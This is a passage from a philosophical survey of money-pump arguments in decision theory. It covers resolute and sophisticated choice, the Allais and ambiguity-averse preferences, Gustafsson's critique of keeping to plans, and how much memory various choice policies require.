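Lotito treats this agent as equivalent to a resolute one, and Machina called resolute choice a forerunner of his approach. The two agents make the same choices here, but for different reasons. On Machina's account, the agent wants the gamble after a white ball is drawn, whereas a resolute agent may have to choose the gamble while wanting the million. Machina answers yes to Raiffa's first question, which is whether it matters what an orange ball would have paid.

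Bradley and Stefánsson find this hard to reconcile with the usual reasons for the Allais preferences. If the agent wants to avoid regret or eliminate risk, it can do both after drawing a white ball by taking the million, regardless of the orange ball it might have drawn. They accept that past chances matter in some cases of fairness, such as Machina's example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, because ignoring the result would take back a chance already given. But nobody has such a claim on the Allais agent.

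They prefer to give up what they call Reduction, the assumption that an agent ranks plans in a tree exactly as it ranks the corresponding one-off tickets. On their view, someone who wants to eliminate risk may prefer the 10% ticket in a one-off choice, but plan to take the million when the choice comes after the draw. This person also prefers to choose after the draw rather than before it. Such an agent wouldn't pay to swap in the first scheme or to lock in the gamble in the second, because it now prefers the 11% chance of $1 million.

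This escapes both schemes without resoluteness, but the person has to value the same prizes at the same odds differently depending on when the uncertainty ends. Etchart-Vincent notes that people often do this, but that it makes probabilities awkward to handle in decision trees. Machina's solution keeps the ordinary arithmetic, but his agent needs to know how far back to count the risks it has borne. Hammond's worry about where a decision tree begins also applies here.

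### When the odds are unknown

Jaffray's agent was ambiguity-averse, meaning that it disliked bets with unknown odds. In Elga and Gustafsson's medical example, one treatment has a well-established 50% chance of curing a patient who will otherwise die. Two others are new, and all anyone knows is that exactly one of them would work. A patient who prefers the established treatment to each of the new ones is ambiguity-averse.

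Their argument that such preferences are exploitable has two parts. First, they show that an ambiguity-averse agent has a preference that it is certain to give up when it learns a particular fact. For example, someone will draw a ball from each of two urns. The "known" urn is half red and half black, but the agent doesn't know the proportions in the "unknown" urn. The agent prefers to bet on the known urn, whether the bet is on red or on black.

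Now suppose the agent will learn whether the two balls match in colour, and nothing else.

- If they match, a bet on red from one urn wins exactly when a bet on red from the other does, so the agent is indifferent between those two bets. The same goes for black.
- If they differ, known red wins exactly when unknown black does, and known black wins exactly when unknown red does.

If the agent would not prefer known red to unknown red on learning that the balls differ, then it would lose its present preference for known red whichever news it received. If it would, then it must also prefer unknown black to known black on learning this, since those are the same two bets under other names. It would then lose its present preference for known black whichever news it received.

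The second part turns this into a pump. Suppose known red is the bet that the agent will stop preferring, and the agent holds a ticket on it that costs $1 to keep. An exploiter will announce whether the balls match, then offer to swap the ticket for one on unknown red at no charge. After either announcement the agent will swap, because it no longer prefers known red and swapping saves $1. Before the announcement, the exploiter offers to cancel both the announcement and the swap for another $1. The agent will pay if it would give up more than $2 to bet on known rather than unknown odds. If it had refused both offers, it would have kept the same ticket and saved the extra $1.

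This tree has the same shape as the lock-in scheme, so it too needs only the weaker assumption behind the Upfront pump. Earlier arguments were less general. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used a stronger form of backward induction in 1988. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein gave an example in 2009 that pumps naive agents, but thought sophisticated agents would escape it. Elga and Gustafsson describe a second pump, shaped like the swap-and-swap-back scheme, for myopic and naive agents.

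Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent can compare any two bets, and that possibilities it has ruled out no longer affect its preferences. Machina's agent rejects the second assumption, while a resolute agent can accept it and still keep to its plan. Elga and Gustafsson also grant that the step from exploitability to irrationality needs further defence, which includes showing that suitable preferences without ambiguity aversion are safe from such pumps.

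An ambiguity-averse agent has a reason to dislike the announcement. Before it, known red has a 50% chance of winning. If the agent learns that the balls match, the chance becomes the share of red balls in the unknown urn, which could be anything. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that we should expect someone who values known odds to avoid news that destroys them, so treating this avoidance as irrational begs the question. But that explains only why the agent dislikes the news. It could hear the announcement and still keep its ticket, so it is paying for protection from its own later choice.

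### Hill's reply

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, questions whether the agent expects to learn exactly what the theorist's decision tree specifies, as many arguments against ambiguity aversion assume.

His example is an investor in a company that is testing a drug. She knows that the drug has a one-in-three chance of performing regularly, but not how likely it is to perform well or badly. She can make either of two choices between bets that each pay $10 million.

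| Choice | First bet pays if performance is | Second bet pays if performance is | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | regular or bad | good or bad | the second |
| 2 | regular | good | the first |

In both cases she prefers the bet with known odds. Now suppose she will learn only whether performance is bad. If it isn't, both choices become the same choice between betting on regular and betting on good. She can't stick to both of her original preferences, which seems to make her inconsistent.

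Hill objects that nobody has said she expects to learn this. She may think the company could report nothing. She might then prefer the first bet in choice 1 if she learns that performance isn't bad, but the second if she hears nothing. Her present preference matches one of the preferences she expects to have, and Hill thinks this is all that consistency requires. He proves that whenever an agent foresees more than one possible report, some ambiguity-averse preferences are consistent in this sense.

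A theorist could tell her which report is coming. Hill answers that if she believes this and is consistent, she must be able to build her beliefs from two parts that vary independently: her beliefs about which report she will get and her beliefs given each report. Beliefs built this way can't produce her two preferences, so if she still has those preferences, she doesn't think she is in the theorist's tree.

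This second answer is the relevant one for Elga and Gustafsson's pump, because their agent knows the whole problem in advance. Hill develops it by considering an agent that can choose whether to receive information. On his account, the agent should judge each option by the beliefs it would have after choosing it, and choosing to learn something may change those beliefs before any news arrives. A consistent agent then turns down free information only if accepting it would mean losing other information it expected to get. If hearing the promised announcement involves no such loss, Hill's agent would have no reason to pay to avoid it, and the pump would fail.

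Hill compares this with insurance, where a homeowner should use the probability of damage given the policy they choose. The comparison seems strained, because a policy can affect the probability of damage by changing how careful the homeowner is, while agreeing to hear whether two balls match doesn't change either urn. If the agent had good reason to treat the unknown urn's proportions as a mystery, it is unclear why the promise of an announcement should change that.

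Hill's reply is more convincing against arguments that ignore what the agent expects to learn. He also observes that arguments that work only on naive agents are less of a threat, because naivety can be criticized whatever one thinks of ambiguity.

### Is independence dispensable?

A 2026 LessWrong post, *On The Independence Axiom*, compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians found they could drop without contradiction. The post points out that Hammond's conditions guarantee independence, but that a resolute agent can avoid money pumps without satisfying independence.

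The post originally claimed that sophisticated agents were also safe, because they never make a plan they later abandon. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that this is wrong on the usual definition of a money pump, because sophisticated agents that violate independence sometimes pay for what they could have kept for free. The poster conceded the point and added a note that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not. The lock-in scheme supports Thornley's objection, because the agent makes a single trade and carries out its plan but still pays for a ticket it already had.

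With that correction, the post is right that a resolute agent can violate independence without being pumped, but it is less convincing on why anyone should want to. It defends the Allais choices by saying that a large safety net makes it reasonable to take more risk. One commenter pointed out that this is backwards. In Allais's original example, people choose the safer option when the other 89% of the probability guarantees them a million, and the riskier option when it gives them nothing.

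The post also relies on ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with Ole Peters, in which an agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. The poster says such an agent is naturally resolute because it evaluates its whole future at once. A commenter replied that an expected utility maximizer also sticks to its plans, so the poster needs a case where the agent's plan requires something it would reject if it reconsidered at that point. The poster did argue that the agent's ranking of two gambles can depend on what happens in a branch they share, which would violate independence, but that doesn't supply such a case.

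The same commenter thought it odd to treat money pumps as a serious fault while accepting choices that satisfy the agent's own preferences less well than an available alternative. A resolute agent with the Allais preferences has to make such a choice whenever it draws a white ball. It turns down a certain $1 million, which it would rather have, for a gamble that pays nothing one time in eleven.

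## Is it rational to keep to a plan one no longer prefers?

A resolute agent with cyclic preferences faces a similar choice at the last node of the Upfront pump. Suppose it planned to keep A. It has refused A-minus and then B, and the exploiter now offers it C. No more offers will follow, and the agent prefers C to A, as it did when it made the plan, but it refuses C because it is resolute.

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops looking plausible once someone explains how it is supposed to work. He finds six explanations in the literature, which differ on what a plan changes. The table applies each explanation to the last node.

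| Version | What adopting the plan changes | What the agent wants at the last node | What it does there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | nothing that it wants | C | refuses C anyway |
| Revision | its ranking of the outcomes | A | refuses C |
| Constraint | what it is able to do | C | can't accept C |
| Second-order | it also wants to be steadfast | C, but it wants to be steadfast more | refuses C |
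| Fine-grained | what counts as an outcome | "A, having kept the plan" | refuses C |
| Conservative | what it does when it has no preference | C | accepts C |

### Choosing against a preference

On the counter-preferential version, the agent refuses C even though it prefers C to A. Gustafsson objects that the description of an outcome should already include everything the agent cares about. If the agent still prefers C after taking everything into account, it has no further reason to choose A.

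The best-known reply comes from David Gauthier. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, Mintoff (2022) quotes Gauthier's view that it can be rational to commit to an action and carry it out, even if another action would be better when the time comes, provided that one's life goes better than it would have with no commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier and McClennen both hold that a rational agent deliberates in the way that best serves its concerns, even if that way does not always pick the best available action.

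Their main example is the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You get the money in the morning, so drinking the toxin that afternoon will only make you ill. You may not hire a hypnotist or make a side bet that would give you a reason to drink. Someone who always takes the best available action knows at midnight that they won't drink, so they can't form the intention, whereas someone who keeps to plans can form it and collect the money. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that the second person is rationally required to drink, which other philosophers find absurd.

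In the Upfront pump, an agent with no commitment would have paid for A. The agent prefers the outcomes of the plans for A and C to that result, but not the outcome of the plan for B. Under Gauthier's test, an agent with a plan for A should therefore refuse C.

The test gives odd results for the Allais preferences. Suppose an agent planned to gamble, has drawn a white ball, and now applies the test. If there is no exploiter, an uncommitted agent would take the sure million. The agent prefers that to the gamble, so the test doesn't support keeping the plan. Now suppose an exploiter had offered to lock in the gamble for $100. An uncommitted agent would have paid and would now face the same gamble with $100 less, so the test supports keeping the plan. Whether the agent should turn down the sure million would then depend on whether someone had earlier offered to lock in the gamble.

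Gustafsson's own answer to Gauthier follows Michael Bratman. At the first node, the agent has a good reason to adopt the plan, because it prefers A to A-minus. At the last node, A-minus is no longer available and the alternative to A is C, so the reason for making the plan has lapsed, just as the reason for intending to drink the toxin lapses once the agent has the money.

This seems right if a choice has to be justified by what it can still achieve. Gauthier would deny that it has to be, so the two sides disagree about what justifies a choice. The toxin puzzle won't settle that disagreement for anyone who doesn't already think it reasonable to drink the toxin.

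In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives plans some weight because deliberation takes time and people need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. They would get little from planning if they kept reopening their decisions. It can therefore be reasonable to carry out an intention without reconsidering it, even if one would have dropped it on reflection, provided that the habit of not reconsidering serves one well over the long run. Bratman limits this to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", which is following a useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. The limit matters in a money pump because the agent has already thought through the whole tree, has learned nothing new, and can see without effort that it prefers C.

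Bratman later added a no-regret condition, under which a rational planner generally avoids changing a plan in ways it will regret. This is good advice for the man with Warren Quinn's electric device, who would otherwise keep raising the setting and then wish he had stopped. But an agent that swaps A for C at the last node of the Upfront pump gets something it prefers, and no later swap will undo that gain. The agent may wish it had taken B, but that regret doesn't give it a reason to keep A.

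### Changing the preference or removing the choice

McClennen's book describes the revision version, in which the agent comes to prefer A to everything else in the tree once it has adopted the plan, and so refuses C.

Gustafsson replies, as he did to Nozick, that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", because an agent that has to give up its cyclic preferences has conceded the argument against them.

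He also objects that the agent is no longer in the same decision problem. Refusing A-minus and revising one's preferences is a different move from just refusing A-minus, so it needs its own branch at the first node. The original tree has no such branch, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz stipulate that preferences stay the same throughout. One could add the branch, but one could also stipulate that revising is bad for the agent. If revising is worse for the agent than losing the exploiter's fee, it will prefer to pay the exploiter.

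The constraint version has the same problem. The agent still wants C at the last node but can no longer accept it, like Odysseus tied to the mast. But Odysseus had an extra option, since he could sail past the Sirens tied or untied. Gustafsson adds that planning doesn't feel like this. Someone who has made a plan and will keep it can normally still break it.

The point about extra branches is questionable, because decision trees list what an agent can do and don't usually have separate branches for the different ways it might make up its mind. Rabinowicz's answer, that a resolute agent decides again at every node whether to keep to the plan, also helps defend the revision version, but not the constraint version, which leaves the agent nothing to decide. Even if the extra branches are a mistake, Gustafsson's complaint about replacing the original preferences still stands.

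Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, offers an answer to that complaint. She argues that preferences between whole options summarize more basic desires, such as the candidate's desires for money and for rank, and so aren't the ultimate standard of rational choice. Those desires may permit more than one ranking of the contracts, so an agent could keep its cyclic preferences most of the time and adjust them briefly whenever they would cost it money. The adjustment wouldn't show that the cycle was a mistake, because both sets of preferences would fit the agent's desires. Paying for A would still be a mistake, because the agent wants the money. On Thoma's account, the agent has reason to give up the cycle for good only if it also wants its dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations.

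This is the best reply to Gustafsson's complaint, but it won't help everyone who defends resolute choice. Gustafsson takes an agent's preferences to express everything it cares about, so for him even a brief change in preference is a change in what the agent cares about. Thoma also thinks the usual arguments for acting against one's preferences fail if preferences are the standard, and are mostly unnecessary if they aren't. If a preference misrepresents what the agent really wants, the agent can ignore it even without a plan.

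### Caring about the plan itself

On the second-order version, the agent prefers C to A but also prefers to be steadfast, and acts on the preference for steadfastness. Gustafsson replies that the axioms of expected utility theory apply to an agent's overall preferences, which include any desire strong enough to decide the choice. The agent then prefers refusing C to accepting it, so a second level of preference is unnecessary.

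A second level might also give way under pressure. Bruxvoort (2023) discusses two accounts of resolutions that rely on one in *Resolution and Resolve*. For Richard Holton, a resolution is an intention plus a further intention not to let anything deflect it. Alida Liberman objects that the same temptation will undermine both intentions. If wanting to know what happens next is a reason to watch another episode, it is also a reason to reconsider the resolution to stop. She replaces the further intention with a desire not to reconsider, which she expects to last because it rests on a separate wish to be an effective agent.

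Bruxvoort answers that temptation can overcome this desire too, and that an effective agent doesn't keep every resolution. An athlete who follows a training plan too rigidly, for example, is likely to get injured or burn out. Bruxvoort recommends developing a character that isn't tempted. In the Upfront pump, that would mean an agent that no longer wants C, which is the revision version again.

Temptation is an imperfect model for the money pump. In Bratman's example, Ann would rather have one beer with dinner and a good book afterwards than more beer and no book, but after the first beer she briefly prefers a second. If she keeps to her plan, she acts on the preference she had before dinner. But the agent in the pump already preferred C to A when it made its plan, so keeping to the plan doesn't mean acting on an earlier preference between those two.

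The fine-grained version includes in each outcome whether the agent kept its plan. At the last node, the agent chooses between "A, having kept the plan" and "C, having broken it", and it prefers the first. Keeping to the plan therefore follows its preferences, even though it can still prefer C to A when no plan is involved.

Gustafsson thinks that this preference is irrational. The agent made the plan to avoid paying for A, and at the last node it no longer faces any payment. Following the philosopher John Broome, he holds that merely having decided to do something is no reason to do it. Leaving the plan aside, the agent prefers to choose C, as it did when it made the plan.

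Some philosophers have hoped that a resolution could work like a promise to oneself and so create a new reason to keep to it. The blog post *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) considers this as a solution to the toxin puzzle, but also raises the doubt whether a fact about the past can give someone a reason to act when the time comes. Another difficulty is that the recipient of a promise can usually release the person who made it, and at the last node the agent would be happy to release itself.

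### Is the lost chance a sunk cost?

The agent might instead care about not being money-pumped. At the last node of the standard pump, it would then prefer "B, not having been pumped" to "A-minus, having been pumped". Gustafsson objects that the lost chance to keep A for free is by then a sunk cost, which no remaining choice can undo, and that a rational agent ignores sunk costs. Robert Nozick has disputed that general principle, though Gustafsson cites a rebuttal. Gustafsson still thinks it is irrational to pay for something one could keep for free, but it needn't be irrational to pay for it once it is no longer available for free.

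The Upfront pump seems to avoid this objection because the agent has lost nothing when it considers the first offer. Gustafsson answers by working backward.

1. After the first refusal, A-minus is no longer available and nobody can pump the agent. Its dislike of being pumped therefore has no effect, and it would take C at node 3 and B at node 2.
2. At node 1 it can foresee this, so it knows that it won't end up with A.
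3. It should therefore treat the loss of A as a cost that will be sunk whatever it does, and choose between A-minus and B on their merits. It prefers A-minus.

The last step in Gustafsson's case against resolute choice is the weakest. At node 1 the agent can still reach A, and only its own later choices could prevent this. Gustafsson made this point himself when critics argued that A was never really available, and he blamed the preferences. Yet in the last step he treats A as already lost. He could reply that he is only working out what follows if the preferences are rational, as his opponents claim, but a resolute agent denies that it will take B at node 2, so it doesn't accept that A is lost.

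Gustafsson allows that agents may sometimes care about how an outcome came about. Machina's mother, who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, may rationally stick to the result. Because it is rational to care about fairness, Gustafsson counts giving a child the treat fairly and giving it unfairly as different outcomes. The disagreement is therefore about whether it is also rational to care about keeping one's own plans. Gustafsson says it is not, and acknowledges that this goes beyond formal decision theory, which doesn't restrict what people may care about. Someone who values steadfastness for its own sake has little reason to accept his restriction. But they have to value it already, because Gustafsson is right that being open to a money pump is no reason to value it.

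### Plans that only break ties

On the conservative version, an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This does not protect the agent in the Upfront pump. The agent would prefer C at the last node and take it, and because it can foresee this, it pays at the first node.

The conservative version helps agents that can't compare some of their options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either. Abraham may then set out for the mountain, but turn back at the foot of it because he still can't rank the two. Turning back is worse than never having set out, since he has already damaged his son's trust. If he had followed the conservative version, he would have stayed at home or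 gone through with the sacrifice.

An agent like this never acts against a preference, so Gustafsson needs a different objection. He asks what would be wrong with leaving the plan if the agent doesn't prefer to stay. In his pump for such agents, the agent passes up B because it plans to keep A, and then has to choose between A and B-minus, which it can't rank. Its only reason to rule out a plan for B-minus was that B was better, and B is no longer available. Taking B-minus makes the earlier refusal of B look foolish, but he thinks that doesn't make it irrational to take B-minus now. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says the same about a policy of ruling out A-minus, since the agent's earlier chance to choose A should not concern it at the later node.

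That argument shows at most that the agent may rationally leave its plan. The agent may also rationally stay, and one that always stays avoids the loss without being irrational. Gustafsson argues against the claim that rationality requires it to stay. Altner, who builds on Gauthier and is interested in choices that reasons leave open, suggests that an earlier self may sometimes have rational authority over the self that acts. But an agent that only wants to avoid losing money doesn't need to settle whether the earlier self has this authority, because a habit of keeping to its plans is enough.

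### The dilemma

In the 2026 exchange about independence, Elliott Thornley summarized Gustafsson's chapter as a dilemma. Either the resolute agent acts against its preferences at the moment of choice, which seems irrational, or it has changed its preferences and so no longer defends the original ones.

The dilemma fits the counter-preferential and revision versions well. It doesn't cover the fine-grained version, because the agent there does what it prefers and may have cared about keeping plans from the start. To reject that version, Gustafsson needs his separate claim that it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake.

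Thoma's *Preferences* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that acting against a preference is always irrational. When an agent with cyclic preferences chooses from the full menu, the uncovered-choice rule already permits it to take one outcome even though it prefers another. Thoma argues that if this is acceptable in a single choice, it is no worse in a series. She suggests requiring that agents with cyclic preferences never foreseeably end up with a covered outcome, which rules out A-minus.

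Gustafsson could reply that the two cases differ. In the single choice, the agent must go against some preference, but at the last node of the Upfront pump only A and C are left, and the agent can take the one it prefers. The parallel holds only if options that were available earlier still count, and Thoma acknowledges that her proposal means giving up the view that rationality applies only to single moments.

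Her requirement is also weaker than resolute choice. It would allow the agent to take C at the last node, since C isn't covered. The agent only has to refuse A-minus at the first node, when all four outcomes are still available. In the standard pump, however, the agent has to refuse A-minus at the end because A was available at the beginning.

Thoma was commenting on the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, who also thinks that rationality can require people to choose against their preferences. In *Choosing Well* (2023), Andreou argues that people sort outcomes into categories such as "good" and "terrible" as well as comparing them, and that a series of choices shouldn't leave them in a worse category than necessary. This rules out turning Quinn's device up to 1,000 but not paying a small fee for A, which may leave the agent in the same category, so Andreou adds a separate principle against ending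 up with an option that differs from another only in being worse in one respect. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou defends a form of resoluteness based, like Gauthier's and McClennen's, on the benefits of a way of deliberating.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are essential. Suppose you take a break from writing a memo to surf the web. You won't finish the memo if you surf for too long, though no single extra second makes the difference. They argue that you need to stop while you can still finish, and that you may stop at a moment when carrying on would be slightly better, whether or not you had planned to stop then. Their argument suits projects with many possible stopping points, such as the memo or Quinn's device. It helps less at the last node of the Upfront pump, where accepting C wouldn't put any larger project at risk.

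### Wanting the whole course all along

A LessWrong poster writing on independence answered Thornley by denying that the agent's preference ever changes. An agent that maximizes the long-run growth of its wealth ranks whole courses of action. At every node it wants to continue with the best course, so it never has to overrule itself or revise anything. On this view, the agent seems to act against its preferences only if one assumes that its real preferences concern what can still happen from the current node.

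In the Upfront pump, such an agent might prefer refusing all three offers to refusing two and accepting C. It would then keep A willingly. But the pump is meant for an agent that prefers C to A at that node, and this one doesn't. If it can rank all the courses from best to worst, it has no cyclic preferences to defend. An agent whose preferences over courses are cyclic still faces the dilemma, because some plans will require it to turn down a course it prefers.

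The answer works better for the Allais preferences, where it resembles Machina's view that risks already borne still count. But it then faces Bradley and Stefánsson's objection to Machina.

Gustafsson pointed out a more general problem with splitting outcomes finely, which is that preferences over whole histories can fit any behaviour. Someone who keeps paying to go from Rome to Paris to London and back to Rome may enjoy travelling. Likewise, an agent that pays at the first node of the Upfront pump may have wanted the history in which it pays at once. This protects the agent's preferences from every pump, but it also defeats McClennen's argument, because we can then no longer say that the sophisticated agent does worse by its own standards.

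The poster made the same complaint about some defenders of independence. They explain the Allais choices by treating "$0 with disappointment" as a different outcome from plain $0, which the poster said makes independence impossible to violate. Maximizing long-run growth is a definite rule that forbids many choices, so the poster's own agent can't justify just anything. But then the answer defends only that agent, not a resolute agent with the candidate's preferences among the three contracts.

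### An ability, not a requirement

Rabinowicz regards resoluteness as a useful form of self-control, but he doesn't think rationality requires it. In his terms, rationality in action is a local requirement rather than a global one. Whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when making it.

Self-control still affects what one should do now, as in Rabinowicz's wise choice. In the Upfront pump, an agent that can keep to a plan may rationally refuse A-minus, while an agent that can't may rationally pay, although it would be better off with more self-control.

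He compares this with the couple who own things jointly but trade separately. An exploiter can also profit from a disagreement about beliefs. If the wife thinks her husband is too sceptical about some claim, a bookmaker can sell her the two bets he sold to the woman who feared brainwashing, then buy the second one back from the husband at a lower price. The wife isn't irrational just because she doesn't control her husband's decisions, and Rabinowicz says the same of a person who doesn't fully control their own later decisions. People need some unity over time to make plans, but not so much that nobody could exploit them. But he does expect a rational agent to control together the decisions they make at the same moment.

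This explains why an agent that lacks resoluteness need not be irrational, but not yet why a resolute agent is rational when it refuses C. If rationality depends on what the agent values at the time, an agent that values C more than A at the last node should take C. Rabinowicz therefore needs something like the revision version, in which the agent has come to regard A as the better choice by the last node. Gustafsson would call that a surrender. But Rabinowicz never accepted that paying the exploiter proves the original preferences irrational, so on his view an agent can set them aside for the length of a plan without admitting they were a mistake.

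## Which policies need a memory of earlier decisions?

An agent that sets its preferences aside for the length of a plan has to carry something from the first node to the last. How much it has to carry depends on its policy. At a later node, the agent might know:

- its position, meaning what it holds and which offers can still come
- the starting menu, meaning every outcome it could have reached from the first node
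- the plan it adopted at the first node.

An agent's position concerns only what lies ahead, so two agents with different histories can be in the same position. In the repeated-offer pump, an agent reaches node 5 by taking C and then refusing B. It reaches node 6 by refusing C and then taking C when the exploiter offers it again. At both nodes the agent holds C, and the exploiter is making a last offer of B.

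To find out what a policy needs, one can erase each kind of information and trace the policy through the pumps again.

### Policies that look only ahead

The myopic agent needs the least information, only what it holds and what the exploiter is offering. If it had a perfect record of every trade in the standard pump, it would know at node 3 that it once held A and that A-minus is A with a fee taken off. It would still accept the trade, because its policy doesn't use the record. Perfect recall alone therefore doesn't protect an agent.

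The naive agent needs to know its position because it has to list the plans still open to it. It doesn't need to remember the starting menu, since it starts afresh at every node. Remembering its plan can help only with ties, such as the three-way tie at node 2 of the standard pump, where an agent that remembers planning for C may stop. There is no tie at node 3, so remembering its plan for B makes no difference there.

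The sophisticated agent needs to know its position in the tree and to forecast its own later choices. It works out the forecast from its preferences and the rest of the tree, so erasing its memory of earlier decisions doesn't change what it chooses. It takes B at nodes 5 and 6 however it got there, as separability requires.

Erasing the agent's knowledge of its position in the sequence does far more damage. If the agent sees only the current offer and assumes no more will follow, it has no later choices to reason back from. In the standard pump it takes C, then B, then A-minus, just as the myopic agent does.

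A better memory would not stop the sophisticated agent from paying in the Upfront pump. The agent pays on its first move, before it has anything to remember, because it expects to ignore the past at node 2.

History can still affect the forecast if, as Binmore worried, an irrational choice gives the agent reason to distrust itself afterwards. Gustafsson's example of an agent that escapes the repeated-offer pump depends on this, because the agent expects to choose differently at nodes 5 and 6. An agent that knows only its position can't expect to choose differently at those nodes, so it can't escape this way.

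### What a resolute agent has to keep

Suppose two agents have the same cyclic preferences and each is choosing between B and A-minus. One has just reached node 3 of the standard pump, and the other has never had any other options. If both are resolute, the first refuses A-minus and the second takes it. Their preferences and current options are the same, so the first agent must be relying on some further information when it refuses.

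An agent that remembers its plan can avoid ending up with A-minus. So can an agent that has forgotten its plan but remembers the starting menu, if it always moves so that it can still reach an option that was choiceworthy on that menu. One can prove by induction that an agent following this rule never ends up with A-minus in a tree without chance events.

1. At the first node, something choiceworthy is within reach, because the cycle is benign.
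2. Suppose that something choiceworthy is within reach at a later node. Chance can't intervene, so at least one of the agent's moves keeps that outcome within reach. The rule therefore always permits some move, and after any move it permits, something choiceworthy is still within reach.
3. The tree is finite, so the agent eventually reaches an end, where a single outcome remains. By step 2 that outcome is choiceworthy, and A-minus isn't.

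The next table shows where a resolute agent can end up after forgetting its plan, the starting menu, or both. In every case, the agent uses the uncovered-choice rule and always knows its position.

| What the agent forgets | Standard pump | Repeated-offer pump | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | the planned outcome | the planned outcome | the planned outcome |
| the starting menu | the planned outcome | the planned outcome | the planned outcome |
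| the plan | A, B or C | A, B or C | A, B or C |
| both | A, C or A-minus | B, C or A-minus | B or C |

An agent that forgets both has to start afresh at every node, so it gets the same results as the naive agent.

An agent that forgets only its plan may end up with a different acceptable outcome from the one it planned for. This can matter for McClennen's claim that resolute agents do better by their own standards. In the Upfront pump, an agent that planned for A might end up with B, which it likes less than the A-minus that a sophisticated agent gets.

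In these pumps, a note to refuse A-minus is enough, because the agent can end up with A-minus only by accepting an offer of it. The agent doesn't need to remember the whole starting menu or keep track of its position. In other trees, an early move might lead to a node where only soured outcomes are left, so the agent would also need to know what lies ahead.

### Two fair plans

The proof fails at step 2 if the decision problem can include chance events. In Machina's example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, whom Gustafsson calls Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers giving them equal chances to choosing one outright. She tosses a coin and then gives the treat to one of them, so she has four possible plans.

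| Plan | After heads | After tails | Abigail's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abigail | Benjamin | one half |
| 2 | Benjamin | Abigail | one half |
| 3 | Abigail | Abigail | certain |
| 4 | Benjamin | Benjamin | none |

Plans 1 and 2 tie, and the mother prefers both to the other two. Suppose she adopts plan 1, tosses the coin and forgets which plan she chose. She still knows the starting menu and that an even chance was the only choiceworthy prospect on it.

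If the coin lands heads, giving the treat to Abigail fits plan 1 and giving it to Benjamin fits plan 2, so she can't tell from the starting menu what to do. The same is true after tails. If she would give the treat to Abigail in both cases, she is following plan 3, which is unfair even though each gift belongs to a fair plan. Nobody can detect this from what happens, because plan 1 also gives Abigail the treat after heads.

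In a tree without chance, the agent reaches a choiceworthy outcome at a single end. An even chance involves two ends, and the mother reaches only one, so whether her gift after heads is part of a fair division depends on what she would have done after tails.

Jaffray's justifiable choice has the same weakness. In his example, the agent chooses move 1 or 2 after one chance event and move 3 or 4 after the other. The plans (1, 4) and (2, 3) are both undominated, but the agent picks (1, 3), which is dominated by (2, 4).

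Remembering the starting menu is enough when only one plan is fair. In an example from Bradley and Stefánsson, a decision maker can give a good to one person, R, or toss a coin to choose between two others, B and G, at a small cost to whoever wins. She prefers the coin because it spreads the chances more evenly. After heads she can give the good to B or R, and after tails to G or R. By then the uncertainty is over, and giving it to R seems slightly better because R would bear no cost.

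A decision maker who looked only at the goods still available would choose R. One who remembered the starting menu, even if she had forgotten adopting the fair plan, could work out that this plan was the choiceworthy one and that it requires her to give the good to the winner.

Bradley and Stefánsson explain why a mother who remembers her plan shouldn't toss again. If she tosses again when Abigail wins but not when Benjamin does, she cuts Abigail's chance to a quarter and raises Benjamin's to three quarters. But a mother who has forgotten her plan can fairly toss again if she would do so after either result, because each child still has an even chance. She does need to remember this time which side of the coin belongs to which child.

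### Putting fairness into the outcome

According to Gustafsson, the mother's case does not show that the unreachable part of a tree matters. He counts fair and unfair gifts as different outcomes, so after heads, a mother following plan 1 chooses between giving the treat to Abigail fairly and giving it to Benjamin unfairly. She prefers the first and can still reach it, so her choice respects separability.

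Bradley and Stefánsson think the mother's choice can be modelled with or without dependence on the past. If the outcomes mention only who gets the good, her choice depends on the past. If they also include the chance each child had of getting it, her choice depends only on what she can still bring about, but the one-off version of the problem then needs the same more detailed outcomes. They prefer not to settle which description is right.

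The agent needs memory under either description. If fairness is part of the outcome, a mother who has forgotten her plan can see the treat and the children, but she doesn't know which gift would be fair, and so doesn't know which outcomes she is choosing between. Gustafsson's reply therefore preserves separability as a condition on what makes a choice rational, but it makes the earlier plan part of what the agent has to know about its position.

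Likewise, a sophisticated agent doesn't need to remember its history when the outcomes are contracts and sums of money, but it does when the outcomes include how the agent came to have them.

### Replacing the record with a rule

Halpern and Pass (2022) point out in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* that a single player with perfect recall arguably doesn't need to remember a strategy, or plan. Such a player remembers every move they have made and everything they have observed. At each node, they can work out again which strategy was best at the start and make the move it prescribes. If several strategies tie, they can make the move prescribed by any of them.

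The last step is right for someone who maximizes expected utility, because they can value each branch separately and combine the best parts. It fails for Machina's mother. She has perfect recall in this sense, since she has made no earlier move and has seen how the coin landed. But her preference for even chances violates independence, so combining the best parts of two plans may not give her a good one.

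Halpern and Pass show that ties also matter for an expected utility maximizer that forgets what it has observed. In one of their examples, chance selects left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees which. It can stop and receive 2, or continue. If it continues, it forgets the direction and has to name it. It receives 3 for a correct answer and −6 for a wrong one.

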